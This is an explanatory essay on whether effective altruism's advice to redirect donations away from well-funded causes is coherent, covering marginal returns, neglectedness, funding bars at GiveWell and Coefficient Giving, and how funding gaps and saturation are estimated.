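# Effective altruism's advice to give elsewhere when a cause is well funded: is it coherent, and how is funding saturation judged?

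## The advice and the ideas it rests on

Effective altruism is a movement that began around 2010, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Much of its organisations' advice to donors is familiar, such as choosing charities whose work has good evidence behind it and comparing what they achieve per dollar. The organisations also regularly give the less familiar advice to stop giving to a charity they admire, because it has enough money for now and the next donation would do more good elsewhere.

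GiveWell, an American non-profit that investigates charities and recommends a handful of them, gave this kind of advice in November 2011. Its *Top Charities* (2011) listed two past top-rated charities under a separate heading for those with "limited room for more funding". They were VillageReach, which works on the logistics of African health systems, and the Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit first-time mothers in the United States. GiveWell still called both outstanding. VillageReach had held first place since July 2009, and by GiveWell's count, GiveWell's donors had given it over $2 million in that time. More than $1.1 million of this came in 2010 and covered the charity's needs for the next year or so. When GiveWell announced the coming change, it insisted that this was not a "demotion" but a result of having closed the short-term funding gap. The Nurse-Family Partnership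 had commitments that could carry it through 2015. GiveWell directed new donors instead to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2011) treated this as unusual, asking readers when a charity or evaluator had last told them that, after successful fundraising, needs were now more urgent elsewhere.

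### Give elsewhere, give later, or give work

The most common version of the advice is to give to another charity or another cause. Sometimes the two recipients are closely related. In July 2011, GiveWell told donors who liked KIPP, a network of American charter schools, that its national foundation had no compelling short-term use for extra money, while its Houston branch needed another $1.4 million to avoid cuts and could use a further $12–13 million to open three schools. Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for global health, includes this advice in its method. Under the *Evaluation Criteria* used for its 2025 reviews, it estimates how much each charity can use effectively in a year. Beyond that amount, it would want to check in with the charity and would prefer the money to go to a different one. It will not recommend a charity that could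 not make good use of the extra donations a recommendation brings, however effective the charity's past work.

Other organisations apply the same thinking to whole causes. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a share of their income, observes in *How to find charities that really work* that the most popular causes often need funding less because they already have many supporters. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, works closely with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *Cause Selection* says that, all else equal, it prefers causes that get less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists". 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses the example of mass immunisation of children in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It argues that immunisation is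 extremely effective, but that governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it for that reason, so it is probably not a top opportunity for the next donor.

A donor can also wait. One reader of GiveWell's notice about VillageReach complained in a comment that it had appeared eight minutes after they gave the charity $70, and that with a little more warning they would have held the money until the new recommendations in December. GiveWell has planned to wait on a much larger scale. It once expected to hold back about $110 million for a later year, a practice called rollover, but then found many more good opportunities than it had foreseen and announced that it would be short of money. The same reasoning can also favour giving sooner. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the grantmaker Coefficient Giving explained that it expects much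 more money to reach global health in the coming years, so it wants to spend more now, while saving a life costs less than it will once more funders are paying for similar programmes.

The last version of the advice is to work on a problem directly instead of donating, when good projects have money but lack people. 80,000 Hours became known for earning to give, which its *Earning to give* explains as taking a better-paid job than you otherwise would and donating much of the extra income to people working directly on a problem. That makes most sense when good projects lack money. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Earning to give*, drawing on an argument from 2015, already described the most promising causes as shorter of talent than of funding. *Is effective altruism growing?* later put the money committed to the movement at around $46 billion and described a "funding overhang" relative to the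 number of people. The newest statement of this view is Anschell's *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA* (2026). Anschell would be more surprised if funding in 2028 were less than double its 2025 level than if it were more than eight times that level, and concludes that direct work is gaining value relative to small donations and earning to give. This is one person's guess, not a funder's forecast. A commenter also asked whether the new money would reach animal welfare at all; if not, earning to give for animals might still be a good plan.

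### Why a superb record can mislead

The advice rests on the difference between average and marginal return. A charity's average return is the good it has done per dollar spent so far. Its marginal return is the good the next dollar will do. A new donation can only achieve the marginal return, but charities usually advertise the average.

A hypothetical charity that hands out malaria nets began in the district where malaria was worst and moved on to districts with less malaria as its income grew.

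| Where the money goes | Cost | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First district | $400,000 | 160 | $2,500 |
| Second district | $400,000 | 80 | $5,000 |
| Third district | $200,000 | 10 | $20,000 |
| Total so far | $1,000,000 | 250 | $4,000 |
| Fourth district, if someone pays for it | $200,000 | 5 | $40,000 |

Suppose another charity averts a death for every $8,000 and could do the same in many more places. Its record is half as good per dollar as the net charity's, but giving it $200,000 would avert 25 deaths, compared with five if the money went to the net charity.

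The mistake is also slow to show up in the averages. After someone has paid for the fourth district, the net charity's average is still about $4,700 per death averted, well below the other charity's. If the fourth district could absorb more money on the same terms, donors who relied on the averages could put $1.25 million into it before the two averages met. That money would avert about 31 deaths there, compared with about 156 at the other charity.

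Returns are diminishing when each further dollar does less good than the one before, as happens when the net charity runs out of badly affected districts. 80,000 Hours gives the usual explanation that people take the best opportunities first. EA Forum's *Room for more funding* concludes that estimates based on past averages will overstate what extra money does. It adds that how steeply returns must fall before a charity has "no room" is a matter of definition. Comparing a charity with the alternatives makes the term somewhat less vague. The net charity is saturated because the other charity exists. Without it, an expensive fourth district might again be the best option. GiveWell was in a similar position for much of 2011, when it kept VillageReach in first place after the charity's short-term needs were met because it had nothing comparable to put there.

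### Neglected causes

Nobody can draw up a table like that one for a cause as wide as global health, so effective altruists often fall back on a cruder sign, neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives. Parasitic worms are a neglected problem next to cancer, to take an example from 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?*. The more technical framework from 80,000 Hours shows where this fits, by splitting the good done by an extra dollar into three ratios:

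good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

80,000 Hours compares causes by multiplying their scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved, solvability is the share of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from an extra dollar. The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for work against factory farming, so an extra $1 million raises resources by about 0.0003% for the first and more than 1% for the second. It also thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources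 achieves about as much further progress as the last. On that assumption, if one of two otherwise identical causes has ten times the money, the next dollar does a tenth as much good in the better-funded cause.

The condition "alike in every other way" is important. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that diminishing returns don't guarantee that a neglected cause is the better buy. They mean that extra money does less good in a cause as that cause's funding grows. Another cause may do so much more good per dollar to begin with that it stays ahead even with far more funding. On the logarithmic assumption, a problem with ten times the funding and thirty times the scale of another is still three times as good at the margin. 80,000 Hours accepts a version of this, warning that neglect is a good sign only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. It notes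 that ageing gets little direct research partly because many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about.

"Neglected" also has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. For biomedical grants, Coefficient Giving's *Our Funding Criteria* often treats a problem as neglected when it gets little money relative to the years of healthy life lost to it. A disease that gets $1 billion in research funding can therefore be neglected in this sense even if it is crowded in the other sense.

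### Whose money pays, and where funders draw the line

Falling returns are one reason a gift may achieve less than it seems to. Another is fungibility, which means that one donor's gift can free somebody else's money for other uses. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, GiveWell told donors that disaster relief in Japan had no room for more funding, but said this did not mean the relief was unnecessary or cheap. It believed that the Japanese government and the charities responsible would pay for the whole effort whatever foreigners gave, so a foreign donation might end up paying for other government activities or lower taxes. GiveWell recommended Doctors Without Borders, which also works in places with far fewer resources. It based its judgment about Japan on indirect signs, including the absence of a formal international appeal, and not everyone agreed. A director at the Japanese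 Red Cross told a journalist, "we need lots of money".

Effective altruists call it "funging" when a donation frees up other funders' money, and whether this is a reason to hold back depends on where that money goes. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* describes a large grant for malaria nets to which GiveWell's fund for its top charities contributed $57.9 million. About $218 million more came from GiveWell's other funds and from Coefficient Giving. If donors had given more to the top charities, more of that $218 million could have gone to other strong grants. A donor who trusts GiveWell should mind that much less than if the freed money went to a tax cut in Japan.

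Large funders apply these ideas by setting a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which they will make a grant. GiveWell states its bar as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to very poor people. With a bar of 6x, it would pay for a vaccination programme that it rates at 7x and turn down one that it rates at 5x, even though the rejected programme does five times as much good per dollar as giving cash. GiveWell sets the bar where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it, so it lowers the bar when it expects more money. In 2026 it lowered the bar from 8x to 6x, which means the 7x programme would have been below the bar before the change and above it afterwards, even though the programme itself had not changed.

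Coefficient Giving also has a bar, measured in different units. In July 2026 it halved that bar to a level it considers roughly equal to 4.5x in GiveWell's units. One of its reasons for committing $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations that year was to bring the two bars closer together. While the bars differ, a funder can do more good with the same money by moving it from the pot with the lower bar to the pot with the higher one, which is the same advice given to small donors.

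### Two questions

Marginal advice tells one more donor what to do, taking everybody else's giving as fixed. It is not a plan for dividing all the money, so it may work badly when many people follow it. The second charity in the example above is the right choice for someone with $200,000, but if thousands of donors read the same recommendation in the same week, they may send it $20 million, and it may run out of places to work. Or each donor may assume that the others will fill the gap, and give nothing. Donors would still face this problem if they knew exactly what every charity would do with every dollar.

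Whether anyone has such knowledge is a separate question. When a reader asked in 2011 whether VillageReach agreed that it had no short-term needs, the reply under GiveWell's *Top charities for holiday season 2011* (2011) said that this was GiveWell's own judgement. VillageReach had approved the wording but still had significant funding needs, with "no guarantee" of meeting them. Fifteen years later, people were having much the same argument about GiveWell itself. After the billion-dollar commitment, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) advised people who give thousands to carry on as before, and people who give millions to build up other organisations that could absorb future money. Its author discloses working with a fund that does this. In a discussion under *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), a GiveWell employee asked donors not to act on "probably-wrong heuristics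 about GiveWell's likely absorptive capacity", since nobody yet knows how GiveWell will behave at that size. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell promises to tell donors if it reaches a level of funding at which it thinks they have more effective options, which will require it to recognise that level.

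## How a charity or cause is judged to have enough money

To find out how much money a charity needs, GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators have both started by asking it. They take the amount the charity thinks it could spend well over the next few years, subtract the income it will probably get anyway, and reduce the result if they doubt its plans. The remainder is the charity's funding gap.

### What a charity could spend

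GiveWell (2019) calculated these gaps for its top charities over the next three years. It counted the money each charity already had, the gifts GiveWell expected from the charity's regular donors, and the grants it had just recommended to Coefficient Giving. It left out what other donors would give because of its advice. If it had included those gifts, a charity's gap would have appeared closed before anyone gave anything.

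| Charity and use of the money | Gap | Multiple of cash | GiveWell's priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium: preventive malaria medicine in four countries in 2022 | $36 million | 17x | Highest |
| Against Malaria Foundation: nets in countries where it already works, 2021–22 | $36 million | 17x | Highest |
| Helen Keller International: vitamin A in more counties of Kenya | $1.5 million | 13x | Highest |
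| Deworm the World: deworming in India in 2022 | $1.7 million | 100x | Lower |
| GiveDirectly: cash transfers | Over $450 million | 1x | Lower |
| SCI Foundation: deworming | None identified | – | – |

Deworming in India had by far the highest multiple, but GiveWell ranked it below the malaria programmes. Deworm the World already had enough in reserve to pay for it, and GiveWell didn't think more money would change the charity's plans in the next year. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, could have used several times as much money as all the other charities in the table combined, but GiveWell thought each dollar would do a seventeenth as much good there as in the malaria programmes.

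The size of a funding gap also depends on how far ahead the evaluator looks. Malaria Consortium already had the money to run its programme through 2021, so its whole $36 million gap was for 2022. If GiveWell had looked two years ahead instead of three, it would have found no gap. The longer view was useful because the charity had to order its drugs for 2022 by the middle of 2021. For the SCI Foundation, "none identified" partly reflected uncertainty, because the charity was still finding out whether money from the British aid department would leave gaps in several countries.

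A charity may also overestimate what it can do with more money. In 2022, Animal Charity Evaluators asked charities to project their income, spending and plans over the next 30 months, and rated its confidence in each plan. A plan got a high rating if the growth it proposed was in line with the charity's past growth and lack of money was the only obstacle. It got a lower rating if, for example, the charity would struggle to recruit people or had no experience of the country it wanted to enter. Animal Charity Evaluators then asked what each charity would do with an unexpected $200,000 or $1 million, roughly the amounts that its two levels of recommendation brought in each year.

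In a worked example from Animal Charity Evaluators, the evaluators are highly confident that a charity could use $200,000 and moderately confident that it could use $1 million, and the charity is $100,000 short of the reserves it wants. They might estimate its room for more funding at $700,000 for the following year. That is enough for the lower recommendation but not for the higher one, which required more than $1 million. The $700,000 is a judgement, not the result of a formula, and Animal Charity Evaluators calls its estimates speculative. A charity might run out of good uses for money sooner than expected, or find new ones.

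Evaluators and charities can also disagree about which gap to fill first. When GiveWell (2018) advised its largest funder on grants to Sightsavers, which runs deworming programmes, it recommended $0.7 million for work in Guinea-Bissau, with an estimated cost-effectiveness of 2.4x, over $1.8 million for work in Cameroon, which it rated at 15.4x. Sightsavers strongly preferred the Guinea-Bissau work, and GiveWell trusted its judgement, partly because GiveWell's own estimates for deworming were so uncertain. The same year, GiveWell declined to fill a $4.8 million gap in India that it rated above 20x. Other funders had paid for that work before, and GiveWell worried that they would stop funding valuable programmes if it regularly stepped in. GiveWell can therefore leave a gap unfilled even when it estimates that more money there would do a lot of good.

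### Room above a bar

A list of gaps still leaves open which ones are worth filling. GiveWell's later definition of room for more funding answers this by counting only the opportunities that meet a funding bar. To explain it, GiveWell (2021) imagined a year in which it found just three:

- $5 million for malaria medicine in Chad, at 8x cash
- $5 million for malaria medicine in Burkina Faso, at 8x cash
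- $20 million for cash transfers in Nigeria, at 1x cash

With a bar of 8x, GiveWell has room for $10 million. It doesn't count the $20 million that the people in Nigeria could still use. With the same list, GiveWell would have room for $30 million if the bar were 1x, and for nothing if it were 10x. So a donor can't tell from the list alone whether GiveWell has enough money.

The bar depends on how much money GiveWell expects. If it expects $10 million, it can set the bar at 8x and pay for everything above it. If it expects $25 million, it will have $15 million left after paying for Chad and Burkina Faso. It can then lower the bar to 1x and give the rest away as cash in Nigeria, or keep the money and look for something better. In 2021, GiveWell said it would lower the bar only if it didn't expect to find better opportunities fairly soon and thought that holding the money would do less good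 than spending it on weaker programmes. It budgeted up to $100 million that year for opportunities between 5x and 8x, and planned to hold any other money it couldn't spend at 8x.

GiveWell aims to set its bar so that it can fund everything it finds above it, so the room for more funding will tend to match the money it expects. Before 2021 the two were even closer. GiveWell hadn't clearly tracked how much room it found above a given bar, so it used a year's "room" to mean the money it had directed that year. By that definition, no room could be left over, even if many good programmes went unfunded.

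A donor therefore learns more from the level of the bar than from the amount of room. Consider a donor who trusts GiveWell's numbers and knows of another charity that would use their money at 7x. They should give to that charity if GiveWell's bar is 6x and to GiveWell if its bar is 8x, though GiveWell may have hundreds of millions of dollars of room in both cases.

GiveWell can also count only the room for more funding that its researchers have found. In 2021 it believed that the biggest obstacle to finding more room at its existing bar had been a lack of researchers, not a lack of good programmes. Until then it had looked for programmes better than its top charities, because funding other programmes would leave less money for those charities. When it began to look for programmes that were about as good, it expected the room it found to more than double in a year, to $450 million, without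 drastically lowering its bar. If GiveWell runs out of room, there may still be good programmes that its researchers haven't had time to find.

In 2017, GiveWell said it was unsure whether differences in cost-effectiveness smaller than two- or threefold were real. The difference between a bar of 8x and one of 6x is much smaller than that. A bar is still a sensible way to ration money when the estimates are rough, because the funder has to stop somewhere, but a rejected programme estimated at 5.5x may well be better than a funded one estimated at 6.5x.

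### What "8x" is eight times of

For years, GiveWell measured cost-effectiveness in multiples of the good done by GiveDirectly's main cash programme. It chose this benchmark partly because GiveDirectly could use so much money that GiveWell was unlikely to fund anything less cost-effective. In the example above, the cash in Nigeria is 1x by definition.

In November 2025, GiveWell changed how it defines this unit. One unit is now the value of doubling a person's consumption for a year, starting from $2.15 a day in 2017 prices adjusted for the cost of living in different countries (GiveWell, 2026). Each dollar given produces about 0.003 units, so one unit costs roughly $330. The calculation leaves out any effect of the cash on deaths, health or the wider local economy. GiveWell picked a method that kept the value of the unit about the same, so a programme that scored 8x before still scores about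 8x.

The benchmark, however, is now a simplified model of cash transfers, not GiveDirectly's actual programme. New research led GiveWell to raise its estimate for that programme from 1x to 3–4x the benchmark. GiveWell's estimates therefore imply that a programme that just meets the present bar of 6x is only about 1.5 to 2 times as good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

The change in GiveDirectly's score matters for judging saturation because GiveDirectly could absorb so much money. When it scored 1x, a funder would have had to lower its bar a very long way before cash transfers were worth funding. Now a funder that lowered its bar to 3x could find room for hundreds of millions of dollars at once, if GiveDirectly's capacity is anything like what it was in 2019. Coefficient Giving's bar has been about 4.5x in GiveWell's units since July 2026, which is already not far above 3x.

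### Converting one funder's bar into another's

Comparing GiveWell's bar with Coefficient Giving's takes some work because the two organizations use different units and would also score the same grant differently. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines its unit as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everybody, so $1 given to someone who earns $500 a year is worth 100 units. A year of healthy life is worth 100,000 units. A grant that returns 2,000 units per dollar, written "2,000x", therefore buys a year of healthy life for every $50. Coefficient Giving's bar was roughly 2,000x before the organization halved it.

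Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains in unusual detail how it converts between GiveWell's scores for grants and its own. GiveWell generally marks programmes down more for doubts about the evidence, such as whether a trial's results will carry over to a new place. But it also counts more side benefits, such as the extra income people earn when they are healthier. In 2022, the two organisations analysed samples of each other's grants, and Coefficient Giving concluded that its method scored the same grants 1.18 times as high as GiveWell's. It raised this adjustment to 1.6 after a second comparison in 2025.

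It changed one other number. Coefficient Giving gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, so the conversion depends on how much of the good done by GiveWell's grants is better health. It had assumed 50%, but after looking at a sample of grants it settled on 77%. The two changes together made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better in Coefficient Giving's units, and the published figures do multiply out to this:

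(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 0.50) ≈ 1.36 × 1.06 ≈ 1.44

Under the new conversion, 9x in GiveWell's units equalled about 2,000x in Coefficient Giving's, right at Coefficient Giving's bar. Under the old conversion, a 9x grant would have fallen about 30% short of it. Coefficient Giving therefore expected that, after its $175 million, the last grants each organisation made would be about equally good. It attributed this change of view mostly to the new conversion and partly to GiveWell having raised less than expected, which left better opportunities unfunded.

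The figure of 1.6 is a compromise between two different results. On GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's. On Coefficient Giving's own grants, its estimates were roughly three times GiveWell's, up from 1.27 times in 2022. Different researchers had looked at different grants, and Coefficient Giving found it hard to say what caused the change. It gave the two teams' views equal weight.

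If we apply the two averages separately, each organisation's grants look better on its own scale. A GiveWell grant at 9x would score about 1,400x on Coefficient Giving's scale, well under its bar of 2,000x, and a Coefficient Giving grant at 2,000x would score about 5x on GiveWell's. The claim that the two margins were equal depends on choosing a value between the two averages. Coefficient Giving suspects it is mildly biased towards its own work, and tried to be slightly more generous to GiveWell than its calculations suggested. GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons, because estimates for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions".

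One of Coefficient Giving's examples shows where disagreements like this can come from. It considers paying $350,000 for a team to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. For the scanner to do much good, official bodies have to confirm that it is accurate, regulators have to use it in countries where lead paint is a serious risk, and their use of it has to reduce the amount of lead in paint. Coefficient Giving multiplies its estimates of the chance of each step and gets an expected 0.16% cut in the harm that lead does worldwide, worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, or 6,500x. If GiveWell's researchers thought this three times too high, the scanner would still score just above a bar of 2,000x, but a grant that Coefficient Giving scored at 3,000x would fall below it after the same correction.

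Coefficient Giving applies the same reasoning to whole causes, and advises donors to shift money between them until the last dollar does about the same good in each. This gives "saturated" a definite meaning for a cause, at least within one funder's portfolio, but the judgment is only as reliable as the estimates for the causes being compared.

### Curves instead of gaps

A funding gap is a single number, which suggests that money is useful up to that amount and not beyond it. *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (Dalton, 2017) contrasts funding gaps with returns functions, or returns curves, which give the good done at every level of funding.

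The imaginary net charity in the previous section averted deaths at a cost of $2,500 each in the first district, $5,000 in the second and $20,000 in the third. For a donor who could avert a death elsewhere for $8,000, the charity is full once it has $800,000, enough for two districts. For a donor whose best alternative costs $4,000 per death averted, it is full after one district. If the alternative costs $25,000, the third district is worth funding too. All three donors could decide from the cost per death averted in each district, but a published "gap of $800,000" would help only the first.

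Dalton and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns*, prefer to model diminishing returns with curves. Their main reason, as Effective Altruism Concepts summarises it, is that returns generally fall smoothly, so a charity seldom reaches a point where it suddenly has no more use for money. They argue that even a charity that can't expand can save the money. It then needs less next year, and donors who would have supported it can give to something else that is probably almost as good.

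A reader of Dalton's forum post on the papers asked why a donor shouldn't give directly to the other charity, a year earlier, if it is almost as good. One of the two authors replied that they were claiming only that the value of giving to the full charity probably doesn't drop steeply at any point, not that it is the better choice. If it starts out ahead of another charity and its returns fall gradually, a donor should still switch at some stage. I think the reader's point still holds for anyone choosing between two charities today. But the reply does show that giving slightly more than a charity's funding gap is usually a small mistake, provided that next year's donors notice the charity's savings and give elsewhere.

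Charities often spend money in chunks, so returns don't always follow a smooth curve. A commenter in the same discussion imagined that the Against Malaria Foundation can't order fewer than 1,000 nets. Money for the first 900 might then achieve nothing until someone funded the last 100. But the supplier might accept a smaller order, and a donor seldom knows how close the charity is to its next order. Each extra dollar therefore has some chance of being the one that completes an order, so the expected return on an extra dollar can fall steadily even if the total benefit rises in steps.

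A curve is more useful than a gap, but somebody has to draw it. Funders with little data assume a formula. According to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Coefficient Giving modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with a curve on which

good done by the next dollar ∝ 1 ÷ (total spending)^0.375

On this curve, doubling GiveWell's spending reduces the good done by the next dollar by about 23%, so lowering the bar from 8x to 6x makes room for more than twice as much spending. When GiveWell lowered its bar by that much in 2026, it estimated that the change might add around $90 million of grants in a year when it expected to make about $1 billion. The two figures may be compatible, since the curve could describe what GiveWell might find with years of searching, while the $90 million is what it could add within months. But they would give a donor very different ideas of how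 close GiveWell is to having enough money.

### How closely grantmakers look at the last dollar

The theory behind the advice concerns the value of the last dollar given, but grantmakers seldom estimate it. In 2018, GiveWell said it had no model it trusted of how returns diminish within a single funding gap. It recommended $26.6 million for a gap at Malaria Consortium that it estimated at about $70 million, with an average cost-effectiveness of 8.8x. It guessed that returns wouldn't fall much over that range. Since it was filling less than half of the gap, it saw no good reason to prefer another charity because of diminishing returns.

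Five years later, a reader pressed GiveWell on the same point in the comments on Arjmand's *How we work, #1* (2023), which explains how GiveWell uses cost-effectiveness. The reader had noticed that GiveWell's average estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation was 14.8x, while its bar at the time was 10x. In theory, GiveWell should have kept funding the charity until the next dollar was worth only 10x. GiveWell replied that it usually decides whether to fund a programme in a particular area, such as nets in one Nigerian state. If it looked at six states and four were above the bar, it would fund those four, and their average would be higher than 10x. It had no particular reason to think that the last dollar of a $5 million programme at 15x was worth 10x, and it hadn't explicitly modelled how returns fall within such a programme.

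This is a reasonable way to work if each programme is small and can only be funded as a whole. GiveWell compares states with each other, so it does consider marginal returns, but in large increments. This can go wrong when returns vary a lot within a programme. A $5 million programme could average 15x because half of the money achieves 24x in the worst-affected districts and the other half achieves 6x in the rest. With a bar of 10x, GiveWell would approve the whole programme, although the $2.5 million achieving 6x would do more good elsewhere.

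Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) sets out plans for its fund for effective giving and careers, which supports organisations that raise money for effective charities, among others. In a forum discussion later linked to those plans, one of its grantmakers, whom another participant addressed as Melanie, said the team tends to rely on average cost-effectiveness. The team often provides 70–100% of a newer organisation's money, and she argued that the difference between average and marginal cost-effectiveness matters less when one funder pays for so much. She said they have done more explicit marginal analysis where they pay for a smaller share, but they think most of these organisations are cost-effective enough that more detailed marginal analysis hasn't been a top priority.

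Her argument is sound for deciding whether an organisation should exist, because a funder that pays for everything gets the average return on its money. But the argument doesn't settle how large the organisation should be, since the last two hires might still add little. She replied that these organisations are often so lean that they put off things like marketing, and that an extra hire, such as an adviser to very rich donors, may let them do something they couldn't do before. The next dollar can then do more than earlier ones. This is plausible for a team growing from two people to four, and her team does try to judge individual hires where it can.

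Other donors often use a large funder's decisions to judge how much good more money would do, which can mislead them. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's plans wrote that the fund often pays no more than about half of a mature organisation's running costs, hoping the organisation will find other donors. Yet several people had told the commenter that if Coefficient Giving hadn't filled a gap completely, further money must do little good there. That would be a fair inference if the fund filled every gap that met a strict bar, but here it leaves the gap because it wants other donors to fill it.

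### Adding up a whole cause

80,000 Hours judges how neglected a whole cause is by counting the money and people already devoted to it. It converts these totals into a neglectedness score that rises by two points for each tenfold drop in resources.

| Score | Direct spending per year | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
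| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |

When the columns give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lowest, since that is where most of the resources are. A problem with $1 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff scores 4 rather than 6. Even for an obscure problem, 80,000 Hours assumes somebody is spending at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

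These scores can rank causes, but they contain no bar, so they can't show that a cause has enough money.

The right total to use is also not always clear. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* contrasts malaria nets with a malaria vaccine. Nets last about two years, so the relevant figure is what everyone spends on them within a two-year period. A vaccine has to be invented only once, so the relevant figure is all past spending on the research. Even if a field's budget is small this year, earlier work may already have made the easy discoveries.

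How crowded a field looks also depends on who is counted. Much ordinary medical research, for example, helps to prevent ageing by answering related questions. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct work, and tries to account for indirect work when it scores how solvable the problem is. In the discussion of 80,000 Hours' *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a reader asked how there could still be only 300 people working on the problem. The profile's author replied that the definition was strict, and left out people training for such work and even the author's own time writing the profile. It was also unclear whether to count the office staff of an AI safety organisation.

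Comparisons between whole populations are rougher still. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* compares less than $200 billion a year of overseas aid, for about 800 million people in extreme poverty, with $1.7 trillion of welfare spending in the United States, where about 40 million people live in relative poverty. That is at most $250 a person for the first group and $42,500 for the second. Neither figure is what a poor person receives, because much aid and welfare goes to people outside these groups, and the aid figure leaves out what poor countries spend on their own citizens. But the second figure is at least 170 times the first, so the errors would have to be enormous to reverse the comparison.

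When the differences are smaller, the result can depend on how someone defines each problem. Malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse by defining it differently. It recommends using the same definition to measure a problem's scale and the resources going into it. Counting all the deaths from disease in poor countries but only the money spent on bed nets would make the cause seem desperately short of money.

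## The case that the advice is coherent

Even a funder that knew exactly what the next dollar would do in every cause would need a rule for dividing its money among them. Effective altruists take their rule from elementary economics and base their case for "give elsewhere" on it.

### Equal good from the last dollar

A funder that wants to do as much good as possible with a fixed sum gains by moving a dollar from one cause to another whenever it would do more good there. With diminishing returns, each move lowers the marginal return in the cause that receives the money and raises it in the cause that loses it, so the gain from moving another dollar shrinks. Once the last dollar does equal good in every funded cause, moving money between them can't help. A cause may get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar does elsewhere.

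Suppose causes A and B both save lives and have $10 million between them. When a cause has $x million, extra money saves 60/x lives per million dollars in cause A and 40/x in cause B.

| Money in A | Money in B | Lives per extra $1 million in A | Lives per extra $1 million in B | Where the next dollar does more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $1 million | 6.7 | 40 | B, by six times |
| $6 million | $4 million | 10 | 10 | Equal |
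| $5 million | $5 million | 12 | 8 | A, by one and a half times |

If A has $9 million and B has $1 million, moving $3 million from A to B would save about 24 fewer lives in A and about 55 more in B. Moving another $1 million would save 11 fewer lives in A and only 9 more in B. The advice to give elsewhere therefore applies only while the funding is imbalanced, and an adviser who recommends B in January and A in December could be applying the same rule to different numbers.

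The rule equalises returns on the last dollar given to each cause, which can leave their budgets very unequal. Cause A does more good than B at any given level of funding, so it should get 60% of the money. A donor who always favoured the less-funded cause would give B too much once it passed $4 million. If the total grew to $20 million, the best division would be $12 million to A and $8 million to B, and the last dollar would save lives at a rate of 5 per million dollars instead of 10. This is why funders lower their bar for grants when they expect more money.

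Small donors don't need to split their gifts. A gift of $10,000 hardly changes the returns in either cause, so if A already has $9 million and B has $1 million, the donor should give it all to B. The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) also distinguishes individuals, who may do the most good by giving everything to the option they think best, from foundations, which typically spread their money because returns diminish and because they learn from funding new programmes. People who accept the rule still disagree about how widely a foundation should spread its money. Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, argued for a small set of causes, because returns in the most promising ones are unlikely to fall fast enough to justify many more.

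The fullest academic statement of the rule comes from Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, written when the author was managing director of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Oehlsen rests it on four claims:

- The world has a great deal of suffering that is cheap to prevent.
- The costs and results of different programmes are similar enough to compare.
- Other things equal, it is better to do more good per dollar.
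- Most causes have diminishing returns, especially to money from a single source.

Oehlsen's example is a funder choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, while cancers and other tumours killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. Preventive malaria medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child per year. The funder would start with the best malaria programmes and work through weaker ones until an extra dollar would save as many children's lives if spent on cancer treatment. From then on it would pay for both. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point. Any real donor who accepts the comparison would therefore give only to malaria programmes, and the promise of funding cancer treatment later makes little practical difference.

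The rule also assumes that results are comparable, which limits how widely anyone can apply it. When Open Philanthropy explained its bar in 2021, it applied it only to work on people's health and incomes. For farm animals and the far future it used "worldview diversification", which means dividing money among several moral outlooks instead of ranking everything on one scale. A recommendation to move money from one malaria programme to another can therefore rest on a common unit, but a recommendation to move it from malaria to factory farming also needs a judgement about how much animals matter.

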